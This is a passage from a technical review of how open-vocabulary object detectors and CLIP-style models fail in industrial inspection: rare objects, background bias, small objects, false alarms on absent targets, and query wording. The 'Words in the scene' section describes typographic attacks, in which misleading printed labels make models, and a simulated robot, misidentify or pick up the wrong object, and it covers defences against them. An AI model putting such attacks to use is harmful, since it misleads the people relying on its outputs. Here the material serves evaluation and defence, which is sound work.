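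Detectors show a similar weakness. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, assembled 100 detection datasets on subjects that are uncommon in web training data, with 564 kinds of object between them. Grounding DINO scored an AP of 49.2 on an older collection of more familiar objects and 15.7 on the new one. These are the scores by subject:

| Model | Examples per kind of object | All 100 datasets | Industrial | Medical |
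|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | None | 15.7 | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 13.3 | 9.7 | 3.5 |
| OWLv2 | None | 10.1 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | None | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned | 10 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 17.9 |

Rarity is only one reason for the low scores. Robicheaux and colleagues did not count captions, and they deliberately included names that are poor guides to appearance, such as acronyms, or "block" for a move in volleyball. The last row is the most useful for a plant, because it shows that ten labelled examples of each kind more than tripled Grounding DINO's industrial score. This suggests that the detector could already pick up many of the visual differences between the objects but lacked the link to their names. In a competition on 20 of the datasets, the best entry scored 62.3 on the industrial ones, also with ten examples of each kind.

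Newer detectors have closed the gap between rare and common objects on LVIS. *VL-SAM-V3* (2026) reports that a small version of Grounding DINO scored 18.1 on rare categories and 32.7 on frequent ones. The same paper's best system, which builds on SAM 3, scored 54.0 on rare categories and 51.7 overall. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports 41.8 on rare categories and 40.2 overall.

That is real progress, but objects count as rare in LVIS when few of its own labelled images contain them, and they may still be common in web captions. Results on less familiar images are weaker. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) tested SAM 3 and four other detectors on images taken from high above the ground. SAM 3 led by only 2.27 points on the stricter AP measure, and the paper concludes that matching by text alone still limits all five. OWLv2 did far better than Grounding DINO on these images, whereas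 Grounding DINO had done better on the aerial datasets in Roboflow100-VL. A detector's rank on one dataset is evidently a weak guide to its rank on another, even when both contain images taken from above.

In inspection, this bias probably affects specialised fittings and early signs of damage, but not "person", "ladder" or "fire extinguisher". *Zero-Shot Learning in Industrial Scenarios* (2026) attributes the difficulty of using large vision-language models in industry to the differences between industrial and general images and to a lack of specialist data. It offers a new collection of product defects in 18 subcategories, but factory defects on a clean product are still quite different from a leak on an old pipe.

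### Things out of their usual place

Training a model to match images with their captions rewards it for using any visual feature that helps, and an object's surroundings often do. If most captioned fire extinguishers hang on a wall under a red sign, the model learns to use the wall and the sign as part of the evidence for "fire extinguisher".

In an early test with pictures of birds pasted onto different backgrounds, CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3% of the time over water and 70.1% over land (*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, 2022). *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) then looked for the effect in ordinary photographs. Its dataset, CounterAnimal, sorts pictures of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist by whether the background is common or uncommon for that animal. *SwordBench* (2026), which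 reuses the pictures, gives grass as an example of an uncommon background for polar bears. CLIP models of different designs did markedly worse on the uncommon backgrounds.

Wang and colleagues attributed the drop to the background, but this explains only part of it. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap remains after software removes the background, so the two groups of photographs must also differ in other ways, such as the animals' poses.

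Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined which parts of each picture CLIP relied on. They grouped similar patches, hid one group at a time, and recorded how far the similarity between picture and name fell. They attributed a wrong answer to the background if the patches that mattered most lay outside the animal. CLIP misnamed 32.1% of the photographs in the easier CounterAnimal group and 46.6% in the harder one. The background accounted for only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors, respectively. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

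*Concept Regions Matter* (2026) also introduces a more controlled test, COVAR. It takes 50 pictures of each of 33 kinds of object and uses an image-editing model to put each one in 20 new settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy on the 33,000 edited pictures was on average 23.8 points lower than on the originals, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some kinds of object to more than 50 points for others. The editing could have damaged the objects, but people who compared the edited pictures with the originals rated how well the objects had survived at 4.86 out of 5, according to the paper's supplement.

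Even here, the background caused only about 16% of the errors. CLIP got just over half of the edited pictures right, so the background caused errors in about 7% of all the edited pictures. A new setting can evidently lower accuracy even when the model relies mainly on the object, perhaps because the edit also changes the lighting or how clearly the object stands out.

Other objects in the picture matter as well as the setting. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how strongly pairs of words go together in 400 million captions. Their measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

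PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose that "ladder" and "pipe" each appear in one caption in 1,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in one caption in a million. If they appear together in only one in 10 million, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is −2.3. Because the formula divides by each word's own frequency, a low PMI means that the pairing is unusual, not just that an object is rare.

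Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. Its accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of pictures with the most unusual pairings than on the 5% with the most common ones. The gap was almost as wide for the largest model they tested (13.4 points) as for the smallest (14.8 points). They also pasted small pictures of other things into real photographs, covering at most a tenth of each photograph, and found a gap of 10 points.

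Fine-tuning on pasted pictures cut the gap to 1 point on new pasted pictures but made little difference on generated pictures. If the same holds for plant photographs, fine-tuning on a site's own images would help at that site but might not help at others.

A model may still recognise objects in an unusual pairing. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occurred together in its training data. CLIP's performance was predictable from how often the individual objects occurred in that data. A ladder on a hot pipe should therefore be easier to recognise than an unfamiliar fitting on the same pipe, though harder than a ladder against a wall.

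This bias affects the cases that matter most in an inspection. A hose lying across an escape route needs attention, but a detector is more likely to miss it there than on its reel. The detector may also make the opposite error and report a fire extinguisher where there is only an empty bracket on the right kind of wall. Qu and Xie found a related problem in LLaVA, a general vision-language model that uses CLIP's image encoder. When a question mentioned things that often appear together, LLaVA tended to answer "yes" whatever the picture showed. Services such as Spot's put yes-or-no questions to a different model, so an operator should test it for the same tendency, using pictures in which the equipment is missing.

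These experiments all used models that treat each image as a whole. A detector compares regions of the image with names, which should reduce the influence of distant background. The background still has some influence, because a box always includes some surroundings and a Vision Transformer mixes information from the whole image into each patch. SAM 3's presence score deliberately uses the whole image. This should help the model detect a valve in its usual setting, but might hinder it in detecting a ladder in a place where ladders are not normally found.

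### Small things and unusual angles

Captions usually describe what is large or central in an image, and a small object has little weight in the single embedding a CLIP-style model makes of the whole image. Many of these models also first shrink the image to about 224 pixels across, which removes much of a small object's detail.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect by making further versions of the COVAR pictures. In some they shrank the object, in others they changed the viewpoint, and in others they flipped, rotated, moved or cropped the picture. They tested 18 models, and these five show the pattern:

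| Model (training data) | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, new viewpoint | Accuracy, smaller object | Share of errors driven by background: new background → smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 21.8% | 22.1% | 14% → 38% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 57.6% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 15% → 28% |
| ViT-bigG/14 (LAION-2B) | 61.6% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 18% → 33% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16, 512 pixels (WebLI) | 64.9% | 30.5% | 36.4% | 20% → 39% |
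| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels (DFN-5B) | 65.2% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 16% → 30% |

Shrinking the object lowered each of these models' scores by 26 to 29 points and roughly doubled the share of errors driven by the background. The two biases compound each other because a model relies more on the surroundings when the object provides little evidence. Both make a small ladder on a distant pipe rack harder to identify.

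Larger models were more accurate on small objects but relied on the background about as much as smaller ones. Smaller patches helped. In two otherwise similar models, the background caused 51% of errors on small objects with 32-pixel patches and 31% with 16-pixel patches. Increasing image resolution alone did not help SigLIP 2, whose accuracy on small objects was 37.8% with 384-pixel images and 36.4% with 512-pixel images.

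Cropping was harmless or slightly beneficial, raising accuracy by up to 3.6 points. This suggests that stopping closer to the target or zooming in would be a simple remedy for a robot. Where neither is possible, software can cut the photograph into overlapping tiles and search each one, but this takes longer and may cut a large object in two.

Changing the viewpoint hurt performance as much as shrinking the object, but without a comparable rise in background-driven errors. This could affect inspection robots more than most cameras. People take most photographs from about eye level, whereas a four-legged robot looks up from roughly knee height and a drone often looks straight down. Agarwal and colleagues did not test either position. Each COVAR picture is also built around one main object, so the results for small objects provide little evidence about what happens when a large pump and a small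 gauge compete for the same caption. This competition may be weaker in a detector, which compares separate regions with the query.

### Words in the scene

Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, such as the title on a book cover or the brand on a bottle. Reading these words helps a model match images with their captions, and CLIP learned to read without being deliberately taught. But a word in the picture can outweigh the appearance of the object it is on, so the model may label a dog wearing a tag marked "mouse" as a mouse.

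Researchers call this a typographic attack because they usually study labels placed to mislead. The largest test on real photographs is the SCAM benchmark, which uses handwritten labels. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports that these labels reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 vision-language models. The drop ranged from under 3 points to 66, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

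Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, showed that misleading text also causes errors in detectors. They added such text inside the box of every object in two benchmarks and ran RegionCLIP, the detector trained on image regions that CLIP has named. When they supplied the correct boxes, so that the detector only had to name the contents, its AP on MS-COCO fell from 65.5 to 25.0. With boxes from a proposal network, it fell from 29.6 to 11.0. No industrial plant has a wrong word on every object, so these figures measure how strong the effect can be, not how often it would occur.

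Two defences reduce the effect without retraining the model. Azuma and Matsui's defence adds a learned prefix, a sort of artificial word, before each name in the query, which is meant to make the name match the object rather than a written copy of the name. With correct boxes, the prefix raised AP on the altered MS-COCO pictures from 25.0 to 41.0 and barely changed results on the originals. With boxes from the proposal network, AP on the altered pictures rose only from 11.0 to 14.4.

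The other defence, *Dyslexify*, changes the image encoder. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced CLIP's reading of text in images to a small number of attention heads, the units that move information between image patches. They ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to patches with text. They then switched off heads one at a time, keeping each change only if it helped, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by a full percentage point. They switched off at most about a tenth of the heads. Accuracy on pictures with misleading text rose by up to 22 percentage points on a test with 100 kinds of object.

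Dyslexify suits tasks in which reading does more harm than good, but an inspection robot often has to read, for example to check the number on a valve tag. A plant could use the altered model to recognise objects and separate software to read text. Neither defence removes the problem completely. Iranmanesh and Liu note that SigLIP, a newer encoder that many recent robot models use in place of CLIP, is also vulnerable.

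One experiment tested how misleading printed labels affect a robot's actions. In a simulated home, a robot had to find an object, pick it up and take it somewhere else. With such a label in the scene, it picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 trials. A label could cause this error even when it wasn't on the object. In three of the failed trials, the robot took a knife because the label was visible behind it, inside the same box.

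The figure of 40 in 59 comes from a robot that was already poor at the task. Those 59 trials are the only ones out of 1,199 in which it reached or completed the final step without a label. Iranmanesh and Liu had also added the CLIP stage that names the objects, and they say the original robot, which relies on an older open-vocabulary detector called Detic, is not vulnerable. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a robot uses CLIP to identify objects, but it provides little evidence of how many robots do so. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest, but did not test, flagging any box that contains printed text, requiring the same name from several viewpoints, and checking again before the robot acts.

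This bias can cause errors in a plant even without a deliberate attack, because signs mark where fire extinguishers, eyewash stations and spill kits belong. If an extinguisher is missing, a detector that reads the "fire extinguisher" sign might report it as present, which is the more serious error in a check for missing equipment. A "no ladders" sign could similarly set off a false alarm for a ladder. How the model handles "no" is a question of query wording, but the word "ladder" alone could be enough to trigger the alarm.

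Most labels in a plant are correct, and a correct label should make an object easier to find, so tests can overstate how well a detector recognises the object itself. If every extinguisher in the test pictures has a legible label and a sign above it, the results don't show whether the detector recognises extinguishers or words. An operator can check this by running the detector on photos of hooks with the extinguisher removed and the sign in place, and of extinguishers with the label turned to the wall. The studies above did not test plant signs, so the size of the effect in plants is unknown.

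*From What to How* (2025) traced over 220 CLIP failures to a few causes, including text in the picture, ambiguous names such as "crane", and misleading visual cues. Larger versions of CLIP were better at distinguishing true examples from misleading ones, and more descriptive queries helped, particularly against text in the picture.

### People in the picture

Captions and photographs also reflect people's expectations about who appears with which objects. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) tested whether this affects how well models recognise objects. They took 25,215 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which annotators had labelled the objects and people, and divided them by whether the labels described men or women. They then compared AP between the two groups for each of 408 kinds of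 object. The models were CLIP, Detic and LSeg, which assigns a name to every pixel.

All three models detected some objects, such as neckties, better in pictures of men, and others better in pictures of women. These differences largely cancelled out in the overall average, which made the models look less biased than they were. The differences were also fairly consistent between datasets. For 15 kinds of object, Detic's average precision (AP) differed between pictures of men and pictures of women by more than 5 points, in the same direction in both Visual Genome and MS-COCO.

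The gaps probably come partly from language, because they tended to match associations in word2vec, an older text-only model trained on news articles, which places some objects closer to words for men and others closer to words for women. Part of each gap may also come from differences in what the photographs show. Hall and colleagues found that annotators' idea of a necktie differed between the groups, and that hair was more prominent in one group than in the other. The labels use only two categories and record how annotators perceived people, not how those people would describe themselves.

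The study measured how well models find objects near people, not how well they find the people themselves. It is therefore indirect evidence about a robot that must stop when a worker steps into its path, and it does not show whether such a robot would miss some workers more often than others. Protective clothing might reduce any such difference because it can hide hair, faces and body shape. But it might also cause detection errors if captioned photographs show few people dressed that way.

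The results apply more directly to a robot that checks whether workers are wearing hard hats or harnesses, because these objects appear with people. Hall and colleagues also found that the relation between confidence and accuracy differed between the groups for many objects. A single threshold can then affect the groups differently even if AP is the same for both. Suppose a detector typically scores hard hats at 0.55 on men and 0.45 on women. At a threshold of 0.5, it would wrongly report many more women than men as bareheaded.

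A site can check for this by counting misses and false alarms separately for each group, but it needs enough pictures of each. If 5% of the workforce are women, 200 random photographs of single workers will include about ten women. A detector that misses 10% of women's hard hats could easily make no errors on those ten photographs.

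## What happens when the object in view was not asked for, or the object asked for is absent?

Most objects in a plant are not on the list of things the detector is asked to find. An operator looking for valves, pipes and ladders will not list the fire extinguishers, cable trays and light fittings in the same pictures. If the detector gives one of these unlisted objects a listed name, it makes an open-set error, and the operator gets a false alarm.

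Since 2024, researchers have measured how often this happens and found several ways to reduce it. Most of these methods also make the detector miss some real targets.

### Why the detector picks a name from the list

In the earlier example, the valve had similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 with "valve", "pipe" and "ladder", and so got 88% for "valve". Suppose another region shows a fire extinguisher, with similarities of 0.21, 0.18 and 0.17 to the same three names. All three are lower than any of the valve's, so none of the names fits well. But the softmax depends only on the gaps between similarities, and "valve" leads by more here than it did for the valve. The extinguisher therefore gets about 94% for "valve", 5% for "pipe" and 2% for "ladder".

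Adding "fire extinguisher" to the list of names can fix this error. If the region's similarity to that name is 0.28, the addition cuts the share for "valve" to 0.1%. A threshold cannot fix the error, because any threshold that discards the extinguisher also discards the real valve.

Scoring each name independently with a sigmoid avoids the forced choice. With the same shift and scale as before, the extinguisher scores 0.007 for "valve" and the real valve scores 0.73, so almost any threshold separates them. This works only if unlisted objects have low similarities with the listed names. A garden tap with a similarity of 0.27 to "valve" would also score 0.73, the same as the real valve.

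### The 2024 baseline

Vision-language models learn from a wide range of web images, but Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argued in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that these models are still limited to a list of objects, which is now the list in the query instead of the one in the training data.

They ran seven open-vocabulary detectors twice on each of 4,952 MS-COCO images. In the first run, they queried all 80 object classes and counted the correct detections. In the second, they queried only the classes absent from the image, so a photograph of a dog and a ball would get the other 78 names. Every detection in the second run was therefore an open-set error, unless the image's labels were wrong.

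The detectors made between 20 and 300 such errors per image, but these counts overstate the problem because Miller and colleagues applied no score threshold. Two detectors averaged exactly 300 errors per image and two averaged exactly 100, so they probably returned as many boxes as their settings allowed.

A threshold could not have removed most of the errors without also removing many correct detections. At a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct detections, only 5.9% to 21.9% of the remaining detections were correct, depending on the detector. At a threshold high enough for 95% precision, the detectors kept between 16.3% and 48.5% of their correct detections. These figures pool a run with a complete list and a run with an entirely wrong one, so they do not predict precision in a plant, but they do show that correct and incorrect detections had very similar scores.

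Sigmoid scores did not solve the problem in practice. Four of the seven detectors used them, including the ones that performed best and worst at 95% recall. Ordinary benchmark scores did not predict performance on this problem either. ViLD had the highest AP of the seven but was the worst overall at separating correct detections from open-set errors.

### Longer lists and decoy words

An operator who tries to avoid missing names by listing every possible object may introduce other errors. Miller and colleagues tested this on models that label whole images, adding names from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. As the list grew, the models became less accurate on the original objects and worse at rejecting unfamiliar ones. Each added name gives the model another chance to be wrong, especially if it is close in meaning to a name already on the list. Miller and colleagues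 did not repeat this test with detectors.

They also tried decoys, which are extra entries that stand for "none of these". Some were meaningless words such as "braxl", and others were random embeddings that skipped the text encoder. If a region matched a decoy better than any real name, the software discarded it. The results varied widely:

| Detector | Added decoys | Correct detections | Open-set errors | Precision at 95% recall |
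|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | None | 15,818 | 1,485,600 | 5.9% |
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 13,433 | 239,118 | 27.0% |
| ViLD | None | 16,011 | 1,485,600 | 7.5% |
| ViLD | 100 random words | 15,772 | 1,088,725 | 2.7% |
| RegionCLIP | None | 15,752 | 493,949 | 9.9% |
| RegionCLIP | 5 random embeddings | 8,828 | 5,062 | 77.2% |
| Detic | None | 14,670 | 495,200 | 8.1% |
| Detic | 100 random embeddings | 371 | 0 | 100% |

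Detic's perfect precision is not useful, because it came from discarding 97% of the correct detections. Five decoys removed almost half of RegionCLIP's correct detections. On ViLD, decoys removed a quarter of the errors but made precision worse, presumably because those errors already had low scores. OV-DETR had the best trade-off, but at 95% recall nearly three-quarters of its detections were still wrong.

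A random decoy may lie close to real objects or far from all of them, and only testing can show which, so the names of real objects are a more sensible choice. *QueryAdapter* (2025), a method for adapting a model to a robot's current query, captions objects the robot saw earlier and uses the most common names as negatives. This suits an inspection robot because it passes much the same equipment on every round.

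### When the words change the image features

Detectors such as Grounding DINO, which fuse words and image before scoring, can also mistake an object in view for the one asked for. In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) show Grounding DINO confidently labelling a golden retriever as a tractor when the query was "tractor".

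They trace the error to the fusion layers, where each image patch takes in information from the words of the query. A softmax sets the proportions, which must add up to 100%. If the query is only "tractor", every patch has to take in information from that word, including the patches that show the dog. The error usually disappears when the query also names something in the picture, such as "grass", but adding more names of absent objects does not help.

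Standard benchmarks hide false detections of absent objects because nearly every image in them contains at least one target. Ruis and colleagues tested for these errors by querying each LVIS image, one name at a time, for objects that annotators had confirmed were absent. At a threshold of 0.25, one version of LLMDet, a fusion detector from 2025, made an average of 2.4 false detections per absent name per image. Common and rare names caused about equally many. Images with more medium-sized and large objects tended to produce more, which suggests that crowded pump rooms may be prone to these errors. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports about 21 false "person" detections per image from GLIP in forest scenes without a person.

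Ruis and colleagues then raised each detector's threshold until it made only one false detection per 20 absent names, and measured AP again:

| Detector | Design | AP, ignoring absent names | AP at 1 false detection per 20 absent names | The same, with attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDet (base size) | Fuses words and image early | 46.6 | 12.5 | 34.9 |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | Fuses words and image early | 39.6 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
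| OV-DINO (tiny) | Compares them at the end | 34.9 | 31.6 | Not tested |
| YOLO-World (large) | Compares them at the end | 24.5 | 23.8 | Not tested |

LLMDet is the best of the four detectors by AP, the usual measure, and YOLO-World is the worst. But when false alarms on absent targets are counted, YOLO-World finds almost twice as much as LLMDet, so a plant that relies on published AP could choose a poor detector.

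The attention sinks in the last column are neutral entries added to the query. Patches can take in information from them instead of from an irrelevant name, and the software discards any detection that matches a sink. They resemble Miller and colleagues' decoys, but they also act inside the network, before it computes the scores. They require no retraining, but different detectors need different sinks. Ruis and colleagues found that 64 test images were enough to choose them.

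The same weakness appears when the image does contain targets but the list of queried names is short. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) queried only 8 of the 80 MS-COCO categories at a time. A large Grounding DINO gave a queried name to 52% of the unqueried objects, and a large LLMDet did so for 58%. In one case, Grounding DINO reported a vase as a bowl with a score of 0.294. The percentages include detections with scores as low as 0.05, so a robot with a normal threshold would make fewer of these errors.

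Zhang and colleagues tested why short lists do harm by adding the names of other objects in each image to the list, while still allowing only the original eight names as answers. This raised Grounding DINO's AP at an IoU of 0.5 by 12.4 points, whereas adding the same number of names of absent objects raised it by only 0.65 points. The detector could not report the added names in either case, so they must have helped by changing the image features.

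Zhang and colleagues turned this into a remedy that needs no training. CLIP picks the eight names that best fit the image from a bank of 1,203, and the detector receives them alongside the query but cannot report them. The software first removes names closely related to the query, because they can lower the score of a real target. The names of other kinds of train, for instance, made a real train harder to detect. The number of misnamed objects per 100 fell from 52 to 11 for Grounding DINO and from 58 to 25 for LLMDet. Adding attention sinks reduced these figures to 7 and 21.

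An operator can get much of this benefit by adding the names of other objects to the queries by hand. For a valve inspection, the operator could add "pipe", "fire extinguisher" and "cable tray", and the software could ignore any detections of them. This should help with a fusion detector, but not much with one like OWLv2, whose image features do not depend on the query. It could harm a general model that writes its boxes as text. When Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL all 80 names but allowed it to answer with only eight, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 37.5 to 28.3.

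### A separate estimate of whether the target is there

SAM 3 uses a presence score and training on hard negatives to avoid false detections when the target is absent. Carion and colleagues measured the effect of each with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which here scores the model's yes-or-no answers about whether the named object is anywhere in the image. It is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance. If a test has equal numbers of present and absent targets, and the model makes equally many errors on each, a coefficient of 0.82 means 91% of its answers are right.

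Adding the presence score raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82, though the outlines of objects that were present became slightly less accurate. Training with 30 hard negatives per image instead of none raised it from 0.44 to 0.68. The two experiments used different training runs, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the hard negatives seem to have helped much more than the presence score. Replacing the presence score with a separate AI model's judgement raised the coefficient from 0.82 to 0.86, still below the 0.94 that people reached.

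SAM 3's advantage over LLMDet is small on MS-COCO, an ordinary benchmark, where its box AP is 56.4 against 55.6. The advantage is much larger on Carion and colleagues' own benchmark, which includes many phrases for objects that aren't in the image and discards every detection that scores below 0.5. There SAM 3 scores 55.7 out of 100 and LLMDet 6.8. Some of that gap must have other causes, since the phrases are also more varied than MS-COCO's 80 names and SAM 3 was trained on data from a similar process.

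A presence score can also suppress correct detections. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) examines SAM 3's second output, a map of all the pixels that match the phrase, before the presence score is applied to it. On images of glass objects, SAM 3 returned a detection for "glass" in 93% of the images but for "see-through object" in only 1%. The map located the glass almost equally well for both phrases, with IoUs of 0.88 and 0.84 respectively, so the model had evidently found the right pixels for "see-through object" and then discarded them.

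Wu and colleagues compared SAM 3 with a version whose presence score they fixed at 1, and with their own model, UNVEIL. UNVEIL trains a separate presence component on images verified not to contain the thing named:

| Model | Gives an answer when the target is present | Gives no answer when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| SAM 3, presence score fixed at 1 | 90.5% | 22.4% |
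| UNVEIL | 98.8% | 84.7% |

These figures come from phrases such as "shadow", "camouflaged object" and "edges", which Wu and colleagues chose because they are not ordinary object names. On ordinary names, SAM 3 typically returned a detection in 99% of the images that contained the object, so a query for "fire extinguisher" should be fairly safe from this error. "Obstruction" is riskier because it describes how an object relates to its surroundings, and SAM 3 rejected most such phrases. Nobody appears to have tested SAM 3 on inspection terms.

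SAM 3 can also make the opposite mistake and outline an object that was not asked for. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to suggest a wrong name, and paired each of 2,146 test images with one correct and one misleading phrase. In one example, they placed a teddy bear in a snowy landscape. SAM 3 outlined it correctly for "teddy bear", but also with high confidence for "polar bear". SAM 3 and the other models they tested often drew an accurate outline around an object that did not match the phrase, so a precise outline is not evidence that the name is right.

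### Recognition without a query

A robot could also work without a query set. *Identifying the Unknown* (Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) presents AnomNOVIC, a system that first looks for anything that does not belong in a familiar scene and then names it.

One system uses a network trained to reproduce 7,500 photographs of a robot's empty tabletop. During training, random objects were pasted into the photographs, and the network had to reproduce the table without them and mark where they were. In use, the network redraws the scene as it would look empty. The software draws a box wherever the redrawn picture differs from the real one or the network marks an object directly. A separate model then names the contents of each box, choosing from about 43,000 English nouns without a list from the operator.

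On pictures of 48 unusual objects, such as an audio amplifier and a carabiner, the best version of AnomNOVIC found and correctly named 82.6%. YOLOE, which has a mode that uses a built-in list of 4,585 words, scored 14.2%. The comparison favours AnomNOVIC because it had trained on the table used in the test and YOLOE had not, but an inspection robot that returns to the same stops could have that advantage too.

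Locating the objects was easier than naming them. On a test with more ordinary objects, one version had an AP of 57.5 at an IoU of 0.5 when it had to supply the names itself, and 72.5 when Allgeuer and colleagues gave it a list of candidates. For inspection, a box with the wrong name may be enough, because an alert that something is lying on the walkway is useful even if the system labels a ladder as a trellis.

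AnomNOVIC works only where it has learned what normal looks like. Steam, rainwater puddles or a repainted pipe could trigger it unless the training pictures included such changes. Allgeuer and colleagues also tested it with a moving camera inside an aircraft fuselage, where it detected added objects from viewpoints that were not in its training data. They give example pictures from this test but no error rates, and they did not test whether the system detects missing objects.

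### Searching for something that is not there

Robots often have to search many stored images for one object. Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) tested whether search systems can detect that the object is in none of the images in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*. They used scans of eight apartments, with 100 to 1,000 images of each, and made 100 queries per apartment. About 30% of the queries were for absent objects.

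A fast search works from descriptions prepared in advance. One model captions every image, and the software retrieves the five captions closest to the query. Paul and colleagues then compared several ways to choose the final answer:

| How the system decides | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns the closest caption | 66.7% | 0% |
| A language model reads the five captions | 76.8% | 8.5% |
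| SAM 3 checks the five images | 63.8% | 92.5% |
| SAM 3 checks the five images, then a language model decides | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| SAM 3 checks every stored image | 72.5% | 67.6% |

Without a visual check, no tested system exceeded 9% specificity. The language model was allowed to guess from context, so a caption that mentioned a kitchen sink could lead it to report dish soap. Adding SAM 3 to check the images raised specificity to 92.5%, but the system then missed more than a third of the objects that were present. That trade-off may be good for checking whether safety equipment is missing, but it is poor for finding leaks.

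Checking every image was slower than checking five, and less reliable when the object was absent, because each image is another chance for a false alarm. If errors were independent, a detector that was correct on 99.92% of single images would check 500 of them without a false alarm only 67% of the time. The same calculation gives 99.6% for five images, which is higher than the 92.5% that Paul and colleagues observed. But the search picks those five because they resemble the query, so they are the images most likely to cause a false alarm.

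A trial on a real robot gave similar results. The robot stored about 450 images of campus rooms and hallways, and Paul and colleagues queried 21 objects that were there and 15 that were not. Captions with a SAM 3 check found 18 of the 21 objects present and produced one false report. Because the trial included only 15 absent objects, the true rate of false reports could be several times higher than the observed rate.

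### Why most alarms for a rare hazard are false

Suppose a robot takes 10,000 pictures, of which 10 show a hazard. Its detector has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 2% of the clean pictures. It therefore finds 9 of the 10 hazards and raises about 200 false alarms. The detector classifies about 98% of the pictures correctly, but only about 4% of its alarms are real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 9 false ones, a rate of 0.09% instead of 2%. None of the remedies above comes with evidence that it achieves such a low rate on plant images.

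The calculation assumes one kind of hazard. If the operator asks for 20 kinds, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of the clean pictures will trigger at least one. It therefore matters whether an added name only gives the detector context or can also raise an alarm.

Checking each alarm with a second model can remove most of the false ones. If the second model rejects 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 20 false alarms and 8 real ones remain. The robot now misses two hazards instead of one, but a technician has 28 alarms to review instead of 209. The gain will be smaller if both models mistake the same look-alike objects for hazards.

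False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across stops. If the 10,000 pictures come from 100 visits to each of 100 stops, two permanent fixtures that the detector always misnames would account for all 200 false alarms. The operator could silence the alarm at those two stops, but the robot would then not report a real hazard there.

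## How much does the result depend on the words in the query?

Operators may describe the same target as "person", "hiker" or "person, bag, gloves", and the detector may return different boxes for the same image. In tests so far, renaming the target can have a large effect on its detection, while changing the other names in the query usually has a small one. Negated queries such as "valve without a handle" often fail altogether.

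### Searching a forest for a person

The most detailed test on a robot task is in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). It concerns a small drone that searches beneath the trees for a missing person or belongings they left behind. The test set has 14,980 photographs, with boxes around 20,895 people and 5,723 belongings (clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags) that are lying away from any person.

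The researchers ran four detectors on every photograph. They queried "person" alone, then with one kind of belonging, then with all five. These are the AP scores for people, before any fine-tuning:

| Query set | Grounding DINO | GLIP | OmDet-Turbo | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 56.5 | 48.6 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| person, clothes | 58.7 | 57.1 | 52.5 | 58.0 |
| person, hat | 55.5 | 57.5 | 51.4 | 58.0 |
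| person, shoes | 56.5 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| person, gloves | 56.9 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 58.0 |
| person, bag | 55.2 | 55.8 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| person and all five | 57.8 | 56.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 |

Changing which belongings the query listed with "person" shifted AP by about 3 points in the first three detectors and not at all in OWLv2. Leaving the belongings out had a larger effect on GLIP, which scored 10 points lower on "person" alone than on "person, gloves".

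The difference comes from the architecture. OWLv2's image embeddings do not depend on the query, so the similarity between a patch and "person" is the same whatever else is on the list. The other three are fusion detectors, in which each patch takes in a mix of information from all the words. Zhang and colleagues worked out how added names change this mix in a single fusion step:

new mix = (1 − m) × A + m × B

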